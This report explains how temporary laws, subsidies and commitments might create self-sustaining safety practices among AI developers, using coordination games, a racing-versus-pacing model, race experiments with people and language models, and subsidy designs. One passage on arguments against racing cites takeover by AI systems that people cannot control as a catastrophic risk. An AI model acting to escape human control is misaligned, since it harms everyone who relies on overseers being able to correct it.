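# Can Temporary Measures Create Lasting Safety Norms Among AI Developers?

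## What makes a safety norm self-sustaining?

A safety norm among AI developers is a safety practice that they follow and expect one another to follow. Temporary measures that can start one include a law with an expiry date, a government subsidy that lasts a few years, and a joint commitment by the companies for a limited period. The norm is self-sustaining if no developer has a reason to drop the practice after the measure ends, even without fines, subsidies or legal duties. This depends mostly on what one developer gains from the practice when the others follow it too. The condition can be stated exactly using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

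### The developers and their safety practices

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to the National Law Review, California's AI safety law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Few companies work at this level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on the risks of their most advanced systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. A simple model of the industry can therefore reasonably assume about ten developers.

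AI developers' safety practices usually consist of testing, reporting or auditing. Testing means checking a new model for dangerous abilities before release. At least twelve companies have frameworks describing the tests and protective measures they intend to apply as their models grow more capable, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Published safety reports give outsiders the results. California requires such reports by law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that a developer must publish a summary of a new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic risk assessments before releasing it, and that the state's attorney general can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

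Outside audits, in which people who do not work for the developer check its safety work, are less firmly established than reports. An earlier version of the California bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

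### Ten developers and one audit

Hockey players once had a similar problem with helmets. In 1969, after a stick injured Teddy Green's brain, a player told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but he did it because the other players did. If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts from this remark and develops a theory of yes-or-no choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. Schelling assumes that everyone is in the same position, so only the number of people making each choice matters.

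Suppose ten identical developers each decide every year whether to commission an outside audit. An audit costs 6 units and brings a benefit of 10 units multiplied by the share of the other nine developers that also have one. A developer without an audit pays nothing and gains nothing. These figures are invented. The benefit might grow as more developers are audited because customers can compare audits once most companies have them, and because more auditors learn the work.

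If *m* of the other nine developers have audits, a developer's net gain from having one is

10 × *m*/9 − 6.

If five other developers have an audit, the benefit is 5.56 and the developer has a net loss of 0.44. If six do, the benefit is 6.67 and it has a net gain of 0.67. An audit is therefore worthwhile once six others have one. The adoption threshold is the share of other developers that must follow a practice before following it is worthwhile. Here it is 60 percent, and six of the nine others is the smallest number above it.

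Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, give a general formula for such thresholds in a population whose members meet in pairs. Let *B* be what a player gains by cooperating rather than not when the partner does not cooperate, and *C* the same gain when the partner does. If *B* is negative and *C* positive, cooperation spreads to everyone when the starting share of cooperators is above |*B*|/(|*B*| + |*C*|), and dies out when it is below. For the audits, *B* is −6 and *C* is 10 − 6 = 4, so the threshold is again 6/10. Reducing the loss from cooperating alone, |*B*|, or increasing the gain from cooperating when the partner does too, *C*, would lower the threshold.

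The ten developers can settle into a pattern where all of them have audits or one where none does. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2014) defines an equilibrium as a stable pattern of behaviour in which no individual gains by changing course, given what the others are doing. Both patterns fit this definition. When all ten have audits, each developer earns 4 and would fall to 0 by stopping. When none does, each earns 0, and a developer that ordered an audit alone would lose 6.

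This is a coordination problem because it has at least two equilibria and each developer prefers to follow the practice if enough others do. All ten developers would be better off with audits, but they can still go without them for years. Schelling describes people in this situation as each waiting for the others to switch first.

*No Man is an Island* (Nyborg, 2019) presents nearly the same model for environmental behaviour. People who contribute to a cleaner environment receive approval from other contributors, in proportion to how many there are. If approval matters enough to people, "everyone contributes" and "no one contributes" are both equilibria, with a tipping point between them. Just above the tipping point everyone prefers to contribute, and just below it no one does. Expectations are then self-fulfilling, because people do what they expect others to do.

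Nyborg also distinguishes conventions from social norms. People follow a convention, such as driving on the right, because it is convenient to do what others do, while praise and disapproval help sustain a social norm. The 10 in the audit example could represent either kind of benefit or both. For example, it could combine business from customers who want audited products with the good opinion of other researchers.

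Suppose a legislature passes a two-year law that fines any developer without an audit more than 6. Ordering an audit becomes the cheaper choice even for a developer that expects all nine others to break the law, so all ten comply. When the law lapses, each developer sees nine audited competitors. Keeping the audit is worth 4 and dropping it is worth 0, so they all keep it. The cost and benefit of an audit are the same as before the law, but the audits continue because each developer now expects the other nine to keep theirs. A two-year subsidy of more than 6 per audit would have the same effect.

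A joint commitment may even be enough without any money. Schelling observes that communication can be sufficient in such cases, since nobody has a reason to make the wrong choice once everybody expects the right one. But the developers must believe one another, and it helps a great deal if they can check, because a developer that cannot tell whether six others really follow a practice does not know whether following it is in its own interest. Schelling warns that his analysis mostly assumes people can see what others choose, which he calls an especially easy case. Anyone can read a published safety report, but outsiders cannot see tests inside a company unless the company discloses them.

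### When everyone shares the benefit

The result depends on the assumption that a developer benefits from an audit only if it has one itself. Suppose instead that each audit produces a benefit of 10, split evenly among all ten developers. This could happen if each audit makes an accident less likely, and an accident at one company would turn the public against them all. A developer that pays 6 for an audit then gets back only 1, so it loses 5 by having one, however many others do the same.

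| Other developers with audits | Benefit only for the audited: with audit | Benefit only for the audited: without | Benefit shared by all: with audit | Benefit shared by all: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

In the bottom row, all ten developers have audits, and each earns 4 under either assumption. The difference is in what happens if one developer leaves. If only audited developers benefit, its earnings fall from 4 to 0. If everyone shares the benefit, its earnings rise from 4 to 9, because it saves 6 and gives up only 1.

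When the benefit is shared, there is no adoption threshold, because an audit is never worthwhile for an individual developer, however many others have one. In the only equilibrium, no developer has an audit and each gets 0, when each could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gains by skipping the audit whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all had one.

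If the same two-year law applies in this version, all ten developers have audits while the fine is in force. On the day the fine lapses, each can save 6 by giving up 1, so they all stop the audits. A ten-year law would only delay this. A joint commitment does even worse, because a developer that fully trusts the other nine to keep their word still gains 5 by breaking its own.

A smaller group has the same problem, though its members can still be better off than if nobody cooperated. Schelling asks of any such situation how many people must cooperate for this to be true. For the audits, the answer is seven. The seven audited developers then earn 1 each, while the three unaudited ones earn 7 each. Each of the seven would gain 5 by dropping out, so the group needs something to keep its members from leaving.

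Schelling distinguished improvements that are self-enforcing, once people have reached them or confidently expect them, from those that are not, and he thought this was the important distinction. The prisoner's dilemma is in the second group, which needs coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. Developers that deal with one another for years may be able to make their choices conditional by auditing only as long as the others do. The single-round arithmetic above doesn't account for that possibility.

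It also treats the whole cost of 6 as recurring. Suppose 5.5 of it goes on set-up, such as hiring staff and putting records in order, and each later audit costs only 0.5. Once the law has forced a developer through the set-up, the developer pays 0.5 a year for a return of 1, so it keeps auditing whatever the others do. Ginsburg and colleagues list switching costs among the reasons behaviour can persist after a law has gone. They add that forcing people to switch is wasteful if the switch costs more than it brings. These audits bring more than they cost, since each is worth 10 to the group.

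Researchers disagree about which version describes AI development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lists the thought that a rival will press ahead as one obstacle to slowing down, while *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Both works are about the speed of development. Audits or safety reports could have quite different payoffs, so the question needs a separate answer for each practice.

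### The argument for laws that expire

Lawmakers usually put an expiry date on a law as a compromise, or as a chance to repeal it if it does badly. Ginsburg and colleagues give a different reason, which is that a bad outcome sometimes persists only because of where things started, a condition they call path dependence. The same people, with the same preferences and money, could have settled into a better pattern if history had gone differently. A law can then move them to the better pattern, and once they are there it is no longer needed.

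The main illustration is a city where 95 percent of restaurants allow smoking, but where 10 percent would also be an equilibrium. The city bans smoking in restaurants for two years, and the share falls to zero. When the ban ends, some owners find they earn more by allowing smoking again. The share rises to 10 percent and stops there because no other owner would gain by switching.

According to the paper, licensing 10 percent of the restaurants from the start would be better if officials knew that was the right figure, but they probably don't. The share might naturally settle at 5 percent or 35 percent. A licensing scheme based on a wrong guess would hold the share at the wrong level for as long as it lasted, and would require paying inspectors. A temporary ban is too strict for two years, but after that the owners' own choices determine the share.

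The argument needs a reason for two equilibria to exist, and the paper gives many. One involves a town with twenty bars, only one of them smoke-free, where young customers visit four or five bars a night. If a second bar bans smoking, customers will still come home smelling of smoke from the others, so the bar loses its smokers and attracts nobody new. If ten bars are smoke-free, non-smokers can spend the whole night in clean air, and a bar that went back to allowing smoking would lose them.

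Another of their examples is seat belts. A passenger who buckles up insults the driver where hardly anyone wears one, but not where everyone does. Audits could work the same way. A developer that called in auditors when no one else did might seem to have something to worry about, and a law requiring all ten developers to do it would remove that suspicion.

What happens after the law expires is also evidence. If the share of smoking restaurants settles at 10 percent, a second equilibrium existed. If it goes back to 95 percent, the premise was wrong and the starting point was never the problem. Ginsburg and colleagues therefore want the law to lapse even when it seems to be working, since nobody can judge its success while it is in force. (Whether the trial is worth its cost is a separate calculation.)

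The evidence is less clear than this makes it sound, because something else may have changed during the two years, such as new findings on the dangers of second-hand smoke. The paper suggests trying a temporary law in some places and not in others to tell the effects apart. A lasting change also doesn't prove that the new pattern is better, since a bad equilibrium can be stable too.

A return to old behavior after a law ends also has to be interpreted carefully. Ginsburg and colleagues write that a return to the old level of smoking would show that the market had not failed in the first place. That follows only if path dependence was the only possible market failure, which they explicitly assume elsewhere in the article. The assumption fails for the ten developers who share the benefit of every audit. Their audits stop when the law does, as the libertarian critic of the law would predict,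 and each developer ends up 4 worse off than before. The reversion therefore refutes the case for a temporary law but not the case for a permanent one.

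## Does competition between AI developers have more than one stable outcome?

The ten developers had two equilibria because the invented figures gave the benefit of an audit only to developers that were audited. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, derives the payoffs for the speed of development from assumptions about profit and danger. It compares racing, in which two rival firms both develop at full speed, with pacing, in which both go no faster than safety work allows. Only racing is stable when the danger is small, and only pacing is stable when it is large. Both are stable when the danger is between those levels.

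### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is its total development so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the threshold takes time to catch up with a firm above it.

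A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. Development is free, and the firms discount future profit at rate *r*. They care only about profit, so their only reason to slow down is that a disaster would end it. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

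Because the hazard can rise during a race, they summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much to a firm as it is under the real, changing hazard. If *h* is the effective hazard, mutual racing from a tie at the threshold is worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + *h*)

per unit of current profit, and mutual pacing is worth

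1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Pacing is worth more when *h* is above (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth in profit each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to *g*. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit at the full rate.

The main theorem compares the effective hazard with these two amounts:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has tied firms pacing forever from the threshold.
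- From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, not their past behaviour. The middle region is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

### One slowdown with two possible results

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which makes the cutoffs 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh set the effective hazard between these cutoffs, at 0.9. Mutual pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 and mutual racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both firms would be better off if both paced.

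Suppose one firm is exactly at the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that is racing to catch up. The leader could slow to a speed of 0.5 and let the rival draw level. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again too, and slowing down is worth 0.3396 to it, compared with 0.3448 for racing all along. Losing its lead hurts it slightly more than avoiding a short period of danger helps. If both firms instead pace once they are level, the same slowdown is worth 0.370 to the leader, by the same formulas. Whether the leader benefits from slowing down therefore depends on what the rival does after catching up.

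Once both firms are pacing, the threat of a race can keep them pacing. If each firm would race forever once the other stopped pacing, a firm that breaks away gets 0.345 instead of 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing.

This also means that tied firms with a low hazard are not in a prisoner's dilemma, at least from their own point of view. At an effective hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing 0.4, so both prefer to race. Racing may still harm other people, since the model includes only the firms' profits.

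### What a temporary measure could change

Fudenberg and Koh do not model laws or commitments that expire, so this example is an inference from their theorem. Suppose a law forbids firms at the threshold from developing faster than *g* for two years. If the effective hazard is 0.9, the firms may have been racing before the law only because each expected the other to race. When the law ends, neither firm is ahead, and each has watched the other pace for two years. Continuing to pace is worth 0.4, compared with 0.345 for abandoning it, so they can keep pacing without the law.

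With an effective hazard of 0.4, developers go back to racing as soon as they are free to. When the hazard is above 1, racing isn't an equilibrium, so a law could at most bring about pacing sooner. A change in expectations alone can turn racing into lasting restraint only in the middle region.

Even in that case, the law may fail, because racing is still an equilibrium after the law expires. If both firms expect a race to begin then, they will race.

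A measure can also come too late. To start pacing, firms above the threshold must pause until safety catches up, giving up growth while the danger continues. Beyond a certain distance above the threshold, they prefer to race even if they would have paced from the threshold itself. With the example's figures and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, this distance is about 0.06 units of capability by the paper's formulas. Racing firms cover it in about an eighth of a unit of time. The units are arbitrary, but this time is short compared with the whole race.

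Subsidies for safety research work differently, because they raise *g* and so lower both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. With a constant hazard of 0.45, pacing becomes possible, but only while *g* stays at 0.6. When the subsidies end, the lower cutoff returns to 0.5 and the firms race again. The research already done still leaves the threshold higher than it would have been. But firms below the threshold can race up to it without danger, and once there they face the same choice as before.

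The subsidy could have a lasting effect if the hazard were 0.9. Racing would stop being an equilibrium while *g* was 0.6, and the firms might keep pacing afterwards because they had come to expect it. The theorem assumes a permanent *g*, however, so firms that knew the subsidy would end might behave differently. Faster safety research also doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and does so slowly enough, racing can remain an equilibrium even with *g* close to 1.

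None of this shows which region real AI companies are in. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate the effective hazard, and companies' choices depend on how much danger they see to their own profits. Two companies that disagree about that danger could also disagree about which game they are playing.

### Hidden models

The results so far assume that each firm sees immediately how capable the other is. AI companies often have internal models that outsiders cannot see, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag. A firm deploys each new capability a time *L* after developing it, and only then does the capability become visible, earn money and create danger. This lag lets a firm race in secret and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts.

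Pacing fails with any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can last with any lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. If the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff and the highest possible hazard is below the upper one, pacing can last only when the lag is short enough. With the example's figures and a constant hazard of 0.9, the lag can be at most about 0.61 units of time. With a lag of 0.3, breaking away in secret is worth 0.382, less than the 0.4 from pacing. With a lag of 1, it is worth 0.410, so pacing collapses.

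A long lag therefore turns the coordination problem into something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. This implies that a temporary measure's monitoring may have to continue after the rest of the measure ends.

### More competitors and less calculation

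The computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors have been modelling the AI race since 2019 with a different method, evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than work out an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a team which skips safety precautions saves their cost and develops *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it.

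In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe teams share it as two safe teams would, but they get it *s* times sooner. The teams are therefore better off if all are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But copying favours safety only if safe teams do better on average than unsafe ones when half of their opponents are safe and half unsafe, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). Game theorists call the option that does better in this comparison risk-dominant. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off with safety but copying leads everyone to skip it.

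The zone that they treat as a single region needing regulation has two parts when the law is temporary. Under their payoffs, an unsafe team that faces a safe one wins the whole prize, so mutual safety is an equilibrium only when *p* is at least 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67 percent. Between 33 and 67 percent, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma and would drop their precautions once the law lapsed. Between 67 and 78 percent, mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both equilibria, so teams that a law had made safe could stay safe.

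More competitors make safety harder to reach, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race. With five teams, copying favours safety only when the risk of a setback is above 94 percent, and the same formula gives a threshold of about 98 percent for ten.

But if the prize is very far off, the gains from each round matter more than the prize, and teams mostly adopt safety without regulation. At some low levels of risk, they would even earn more on average by taking more risks. Han and colleagues therefore warn that regulation can do harm when policymakers don't know how long the race is or how large its risks are.

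### People in an idealised race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this kind for money. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Each played as a company against one other participant. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. A round paid each player 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

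The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each. A winner or tied company could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to its share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The race lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who always choose Safe expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect (1 − *p*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the maximum risk. The two totals are equal when *p* is about 13 percent. Above that, two Safe players expect more points than two Unsafe players. The table shows the expected points in each group for players who never change their choice.

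| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With these two strategies, mutual safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least 51.5 percent, and mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when it is at most 92.1 percent. Both outcomes were therefore stable in the groups with 60 and 90 percent risk. In the 10 percent group, mutual unsafe play was the only equilibrium, and it gave both players a slightly higher payoff than mutual safety.

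Real players can change their choice during the race, which makes safety less stable. Against someone who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize at little risk. So always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium once Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the opponent's last move. With a 90 percent risk, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy, while with a 60 percent risk, only unsafe play is an equilibrium.

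Participants chose Unsafe in 64 percent of rounds in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. People were no more cautious at 90 percent than at 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

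The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous one. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Both findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance.

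The experiment makes it plausible that people in a race respond to what their rival does, which a self-sustaining norm requires. It also shows that they can miss the better outcome: at a 60 percent risk, mutual safety was worth more than twice as much as mutual unsafety, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster ruins both firms. The experiment also did not test commitments or a temporary rule.

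Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54 percent. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

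The models' choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. In a separate check of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Pham and colleagues found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time. When they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices only if P meant safe. Simulations with such models are therefore poor evidence of how AI companies would behave.

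### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who want their country to race usually describe something like a prisoner's dilemma. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* quotes this passage as the essence of the view. If he is right, a country does best by racing while its rival holds back and worst by holding back while its rival races, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

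In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from payoffs that fit this view and change them in three steps.

| Payoff to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the catastrophic risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
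| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the payoff of a mutual race because such a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war and a takeover by AI systems that people cannot control. They lower the payoff of racing alone because dominating a rival might require a very large lead, which the rival could prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. They raise the payoff of mutual restraint because countries could cooperate on safety research and on preventing misuse.

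The last row is a stag hunt, a coordination problem named after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each country now does better by matching its rival, whether that means holding back or racing. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes. Taken literally, they would make holding back worthwhile for a country that thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above one in three.

The argument depends mostly on the last step. The added risk in the second row makes the dilemma worse but does not change its structure, because racing is still better whatever the rival does. In the third row, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. Only the gains from cooperation make holding back strictly better when the rival also holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that cooperation would need verification and very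 strong enforcement. If the gains depend on that enforcement, they would disappear when a temporary agreement ended, and the developers would no longer be in a stag hunt.

Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower development would slow safety research too. This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's model, which assumes that *g* is the same however fast the firms go. If pacing reduced *g* from 0.5 to 0.2 in their example, the cutoffs would rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and only a greater danger would sustain pacing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that frontier models may be important for technical research, but reply that many of the risks also call for laws, treaties and social adjustment, which take time whatever the models can do. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use to a developer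 that cannot stop when its models fail them.

The description of an AI risk often fits more than one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several actors with six standard games, and it matched each risk with three on average. Their instructions encouraged multiple matches, so this number may exaggerate the ambiguity. In their examples, they describe capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Both descriptions could be true of the same companies, which might need permanent enforcement to keep them from racing but only a temporary push to start auditing.

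## How strong and how long must a temporary measure be?

To start audits among the ten developers, a temporary measure has to bring in seven of them, because an audit is worthwhile for a developer only when at least six of its competitors are audited too. The other three then gain by joining. The cost of bringing in the first seven depends on which developers the government pays, in what order, and what the developers expect one another to do.

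### The price of the first six audits

The simplest subsidy pays each of the ten developers the full 6 units that a year of audits costs, for a total of 60. No developer can lose by accepting, whatever the others do. But most of the money is unnecessary, because a developer with audited competitors needs less than 6 units.

Suppose the government instead signs up developers one at a time, publishes each contract, and holds each developer to it. The first developer has no audited competitors and needs a payment of 6. The second knows it will have one audited competitor, which is worth 1.1 to it, so it needs only 4.9. The next four need 3.8, 2.7, 1.6 and 0.4. Each payment must be slightly higher than this, because at exactly these amounts a developer would be indifferent to signing. The six payments add up to 19.3, and the other four developers then join without payment.

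*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) sets out a general result from the economist Ilya Segal. If each participant's gain from joining rises with the number of others who join, the cheapest way to make full participation the only equilibrium is to rank the participants and pay each one just enough to join even if only those ranked earlier do. Economists call this divide and conquer. In Halac's smallest example, two people each lose 1 by joining together and 2 by joining alone. Paying each of them 1 makes joining together an equilibrium, but both staying out is also an equilibrium. Paying one of them 2 and the other 1 makes joining together the only equilibrium.

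Identical developers therefore receive unequal payments. The first to be audited ends the year with 10, a payment of 6 plus the 4 that every audited developer earns, while the last four end it with 4 each. Legislators might find this hard to defend, but it discourages waiting, since the payment falls each time a developer signs.

If the developers differ, the order in which a government signs them up affects the total it must pay. Halac gives the example of a firm that raises 2 units of capital from one investor and 1 from another, for a project whose chance of success rises with its capital. The firm must offer returns that cost it 0.4 if it signs the larger investor first and 0.5 if it signs the smaller one first. By the same reasoning, a government should start with the developer whose audit matters most to the others. That developer is probably one of the largest, so the biggest payment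 could go to a company that hardly needs the money.

The contracts also have to be public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can work when everyone can see them, but fail when they are private and a participant who gets an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. A developer that privately receives an offer of 0.4 has little reason to believe that five others have already signed.

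Cheaper schemes exist, but they need stronger assumptions. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) describes one that gives identical players the same subsidy, which is less than the full cost of joining. The players are slightly unsure of the payoffs, and their estimates differ slightly. This leaves a single equilibrium, in which each of two players behaves as if the other were equally likely to join or stay out. Each therefore needs a subsidy equal to the cost minus half the benefit. If the ten developers each expect half of the others to join, the same reasoning gives 6 − 5 = 1 per developer, or 10 in total.

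More pessimistic developers would refuse this subsidy, because a lone audit would still cost them 5. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan considers how a scheme's designer should predict which equilibrium people will reach. For a large class of these problems, a ranked scheme is optimal under any prediction rule more pessimistic than a standard one, potential maximisation. In the audit example, potential maximisation also gives a subsidy of 1.

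A guarantee could cost even less. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of research on incentives, arbitrarily small bonuses are enough if each participant's reward can depend on what the others do. The government could promise to cover any loss a developer makes on its audit and add a token bonus. Each developer would then gain by accepting an audit, whatever the others do, so all ten would accept, none would make a loss, and the government would pay only the bonuses. If some developers refused, the government's bill would peak at 11.3, with three audits. The guarantee works only if the government knows which developers have an audit and the developers trust it to pay.

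| Scheme | Payment to each developer | Total for one year if all ten join |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost for everyone | 6 | 60 |
| One at a time | 6 falling to 0.4 for six developers, nothing for four | 19.3 |
| Equal partial subsidy | 1 | 10 |
| Guarantee against loss | A token bonus | Close to 0 |

A programme that stops slightly too soon may have no lasting effect. The first five contracts cost 18.9. If the government stops there, the other five developers stay out, and the five it paid drop their audits when the contracts end. The sixth contract costs only 0.4 more and brings in everyone.

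*Radical Climate Policies* (van der Ploeg and Venables, 2022) finds a similar effect in a model of drivers choosing between electric and petrol cars. A 20 percent tax on petrol cars matches the damage from their pollution, but most drivers still buy them. A 31 percent tax moves the market to electric cars, and the government can lower it to 20 percent once behaviour has fully adjusted. Alternatively, the government can keep the tax at 20 percent and add a 9 percent subsidy for electric cars, then later remove the subsidy.

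### Subsidies, fines and mandates

A fine for having no audit changes a developer's choice as much as a subsidy of the same size. If the fine is 5, a developer that expects to be the only one with an audit would rather pay the fine than spend 6 on an audit. All ten developers could therefore keep paying the fine, even though one audited competitor would be enough to make an audit worthwhile. A fine above 6 prevents this. So does a mandate that bans developers from releasing a model without an audit, which the legislature can write without knowing what an audit costs.

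Existing penalties may be too small to get costly safety practices started. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Unless fines for multiple violations add up or bad publicity hurts the developer, a penalty of that size can force it to adopt only fairly inexpensive practices if it expects no other developer to adopt them.

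Fines cost the government less than subsidies when nearly everyone complies. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) calculates the total cost of promoting cooperation among players who copy one another's successful behaviour. The institution in the model pays for punishments as well as rewards. Rewards are cheaper if the incentive is smaller than a player's gain from not cooperating, because few players then cooperate and have to be rewarded. Punishments are cheaper if the incentive is larger, because few players then defect. The model is of a prisoner's dilemma, but the same reasoning applies to the audits. If an incentive brings in all ten developers, the government has to pay ten subsidies but doesn't have to impose any fines.

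Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, reach a conclusion more favourable to rewards. In their simulations, pairs of firms choose between a more profitable technology and a less profitable one, and do best if they choose differently. Before choosing, they can sign an agreement to coordinate, under which the firm that gets the more profitable technology compensates the other. An institution with a limited budget can reward firms for signing, and can also either reward them for keeping the agreement or punish them for breaking it.

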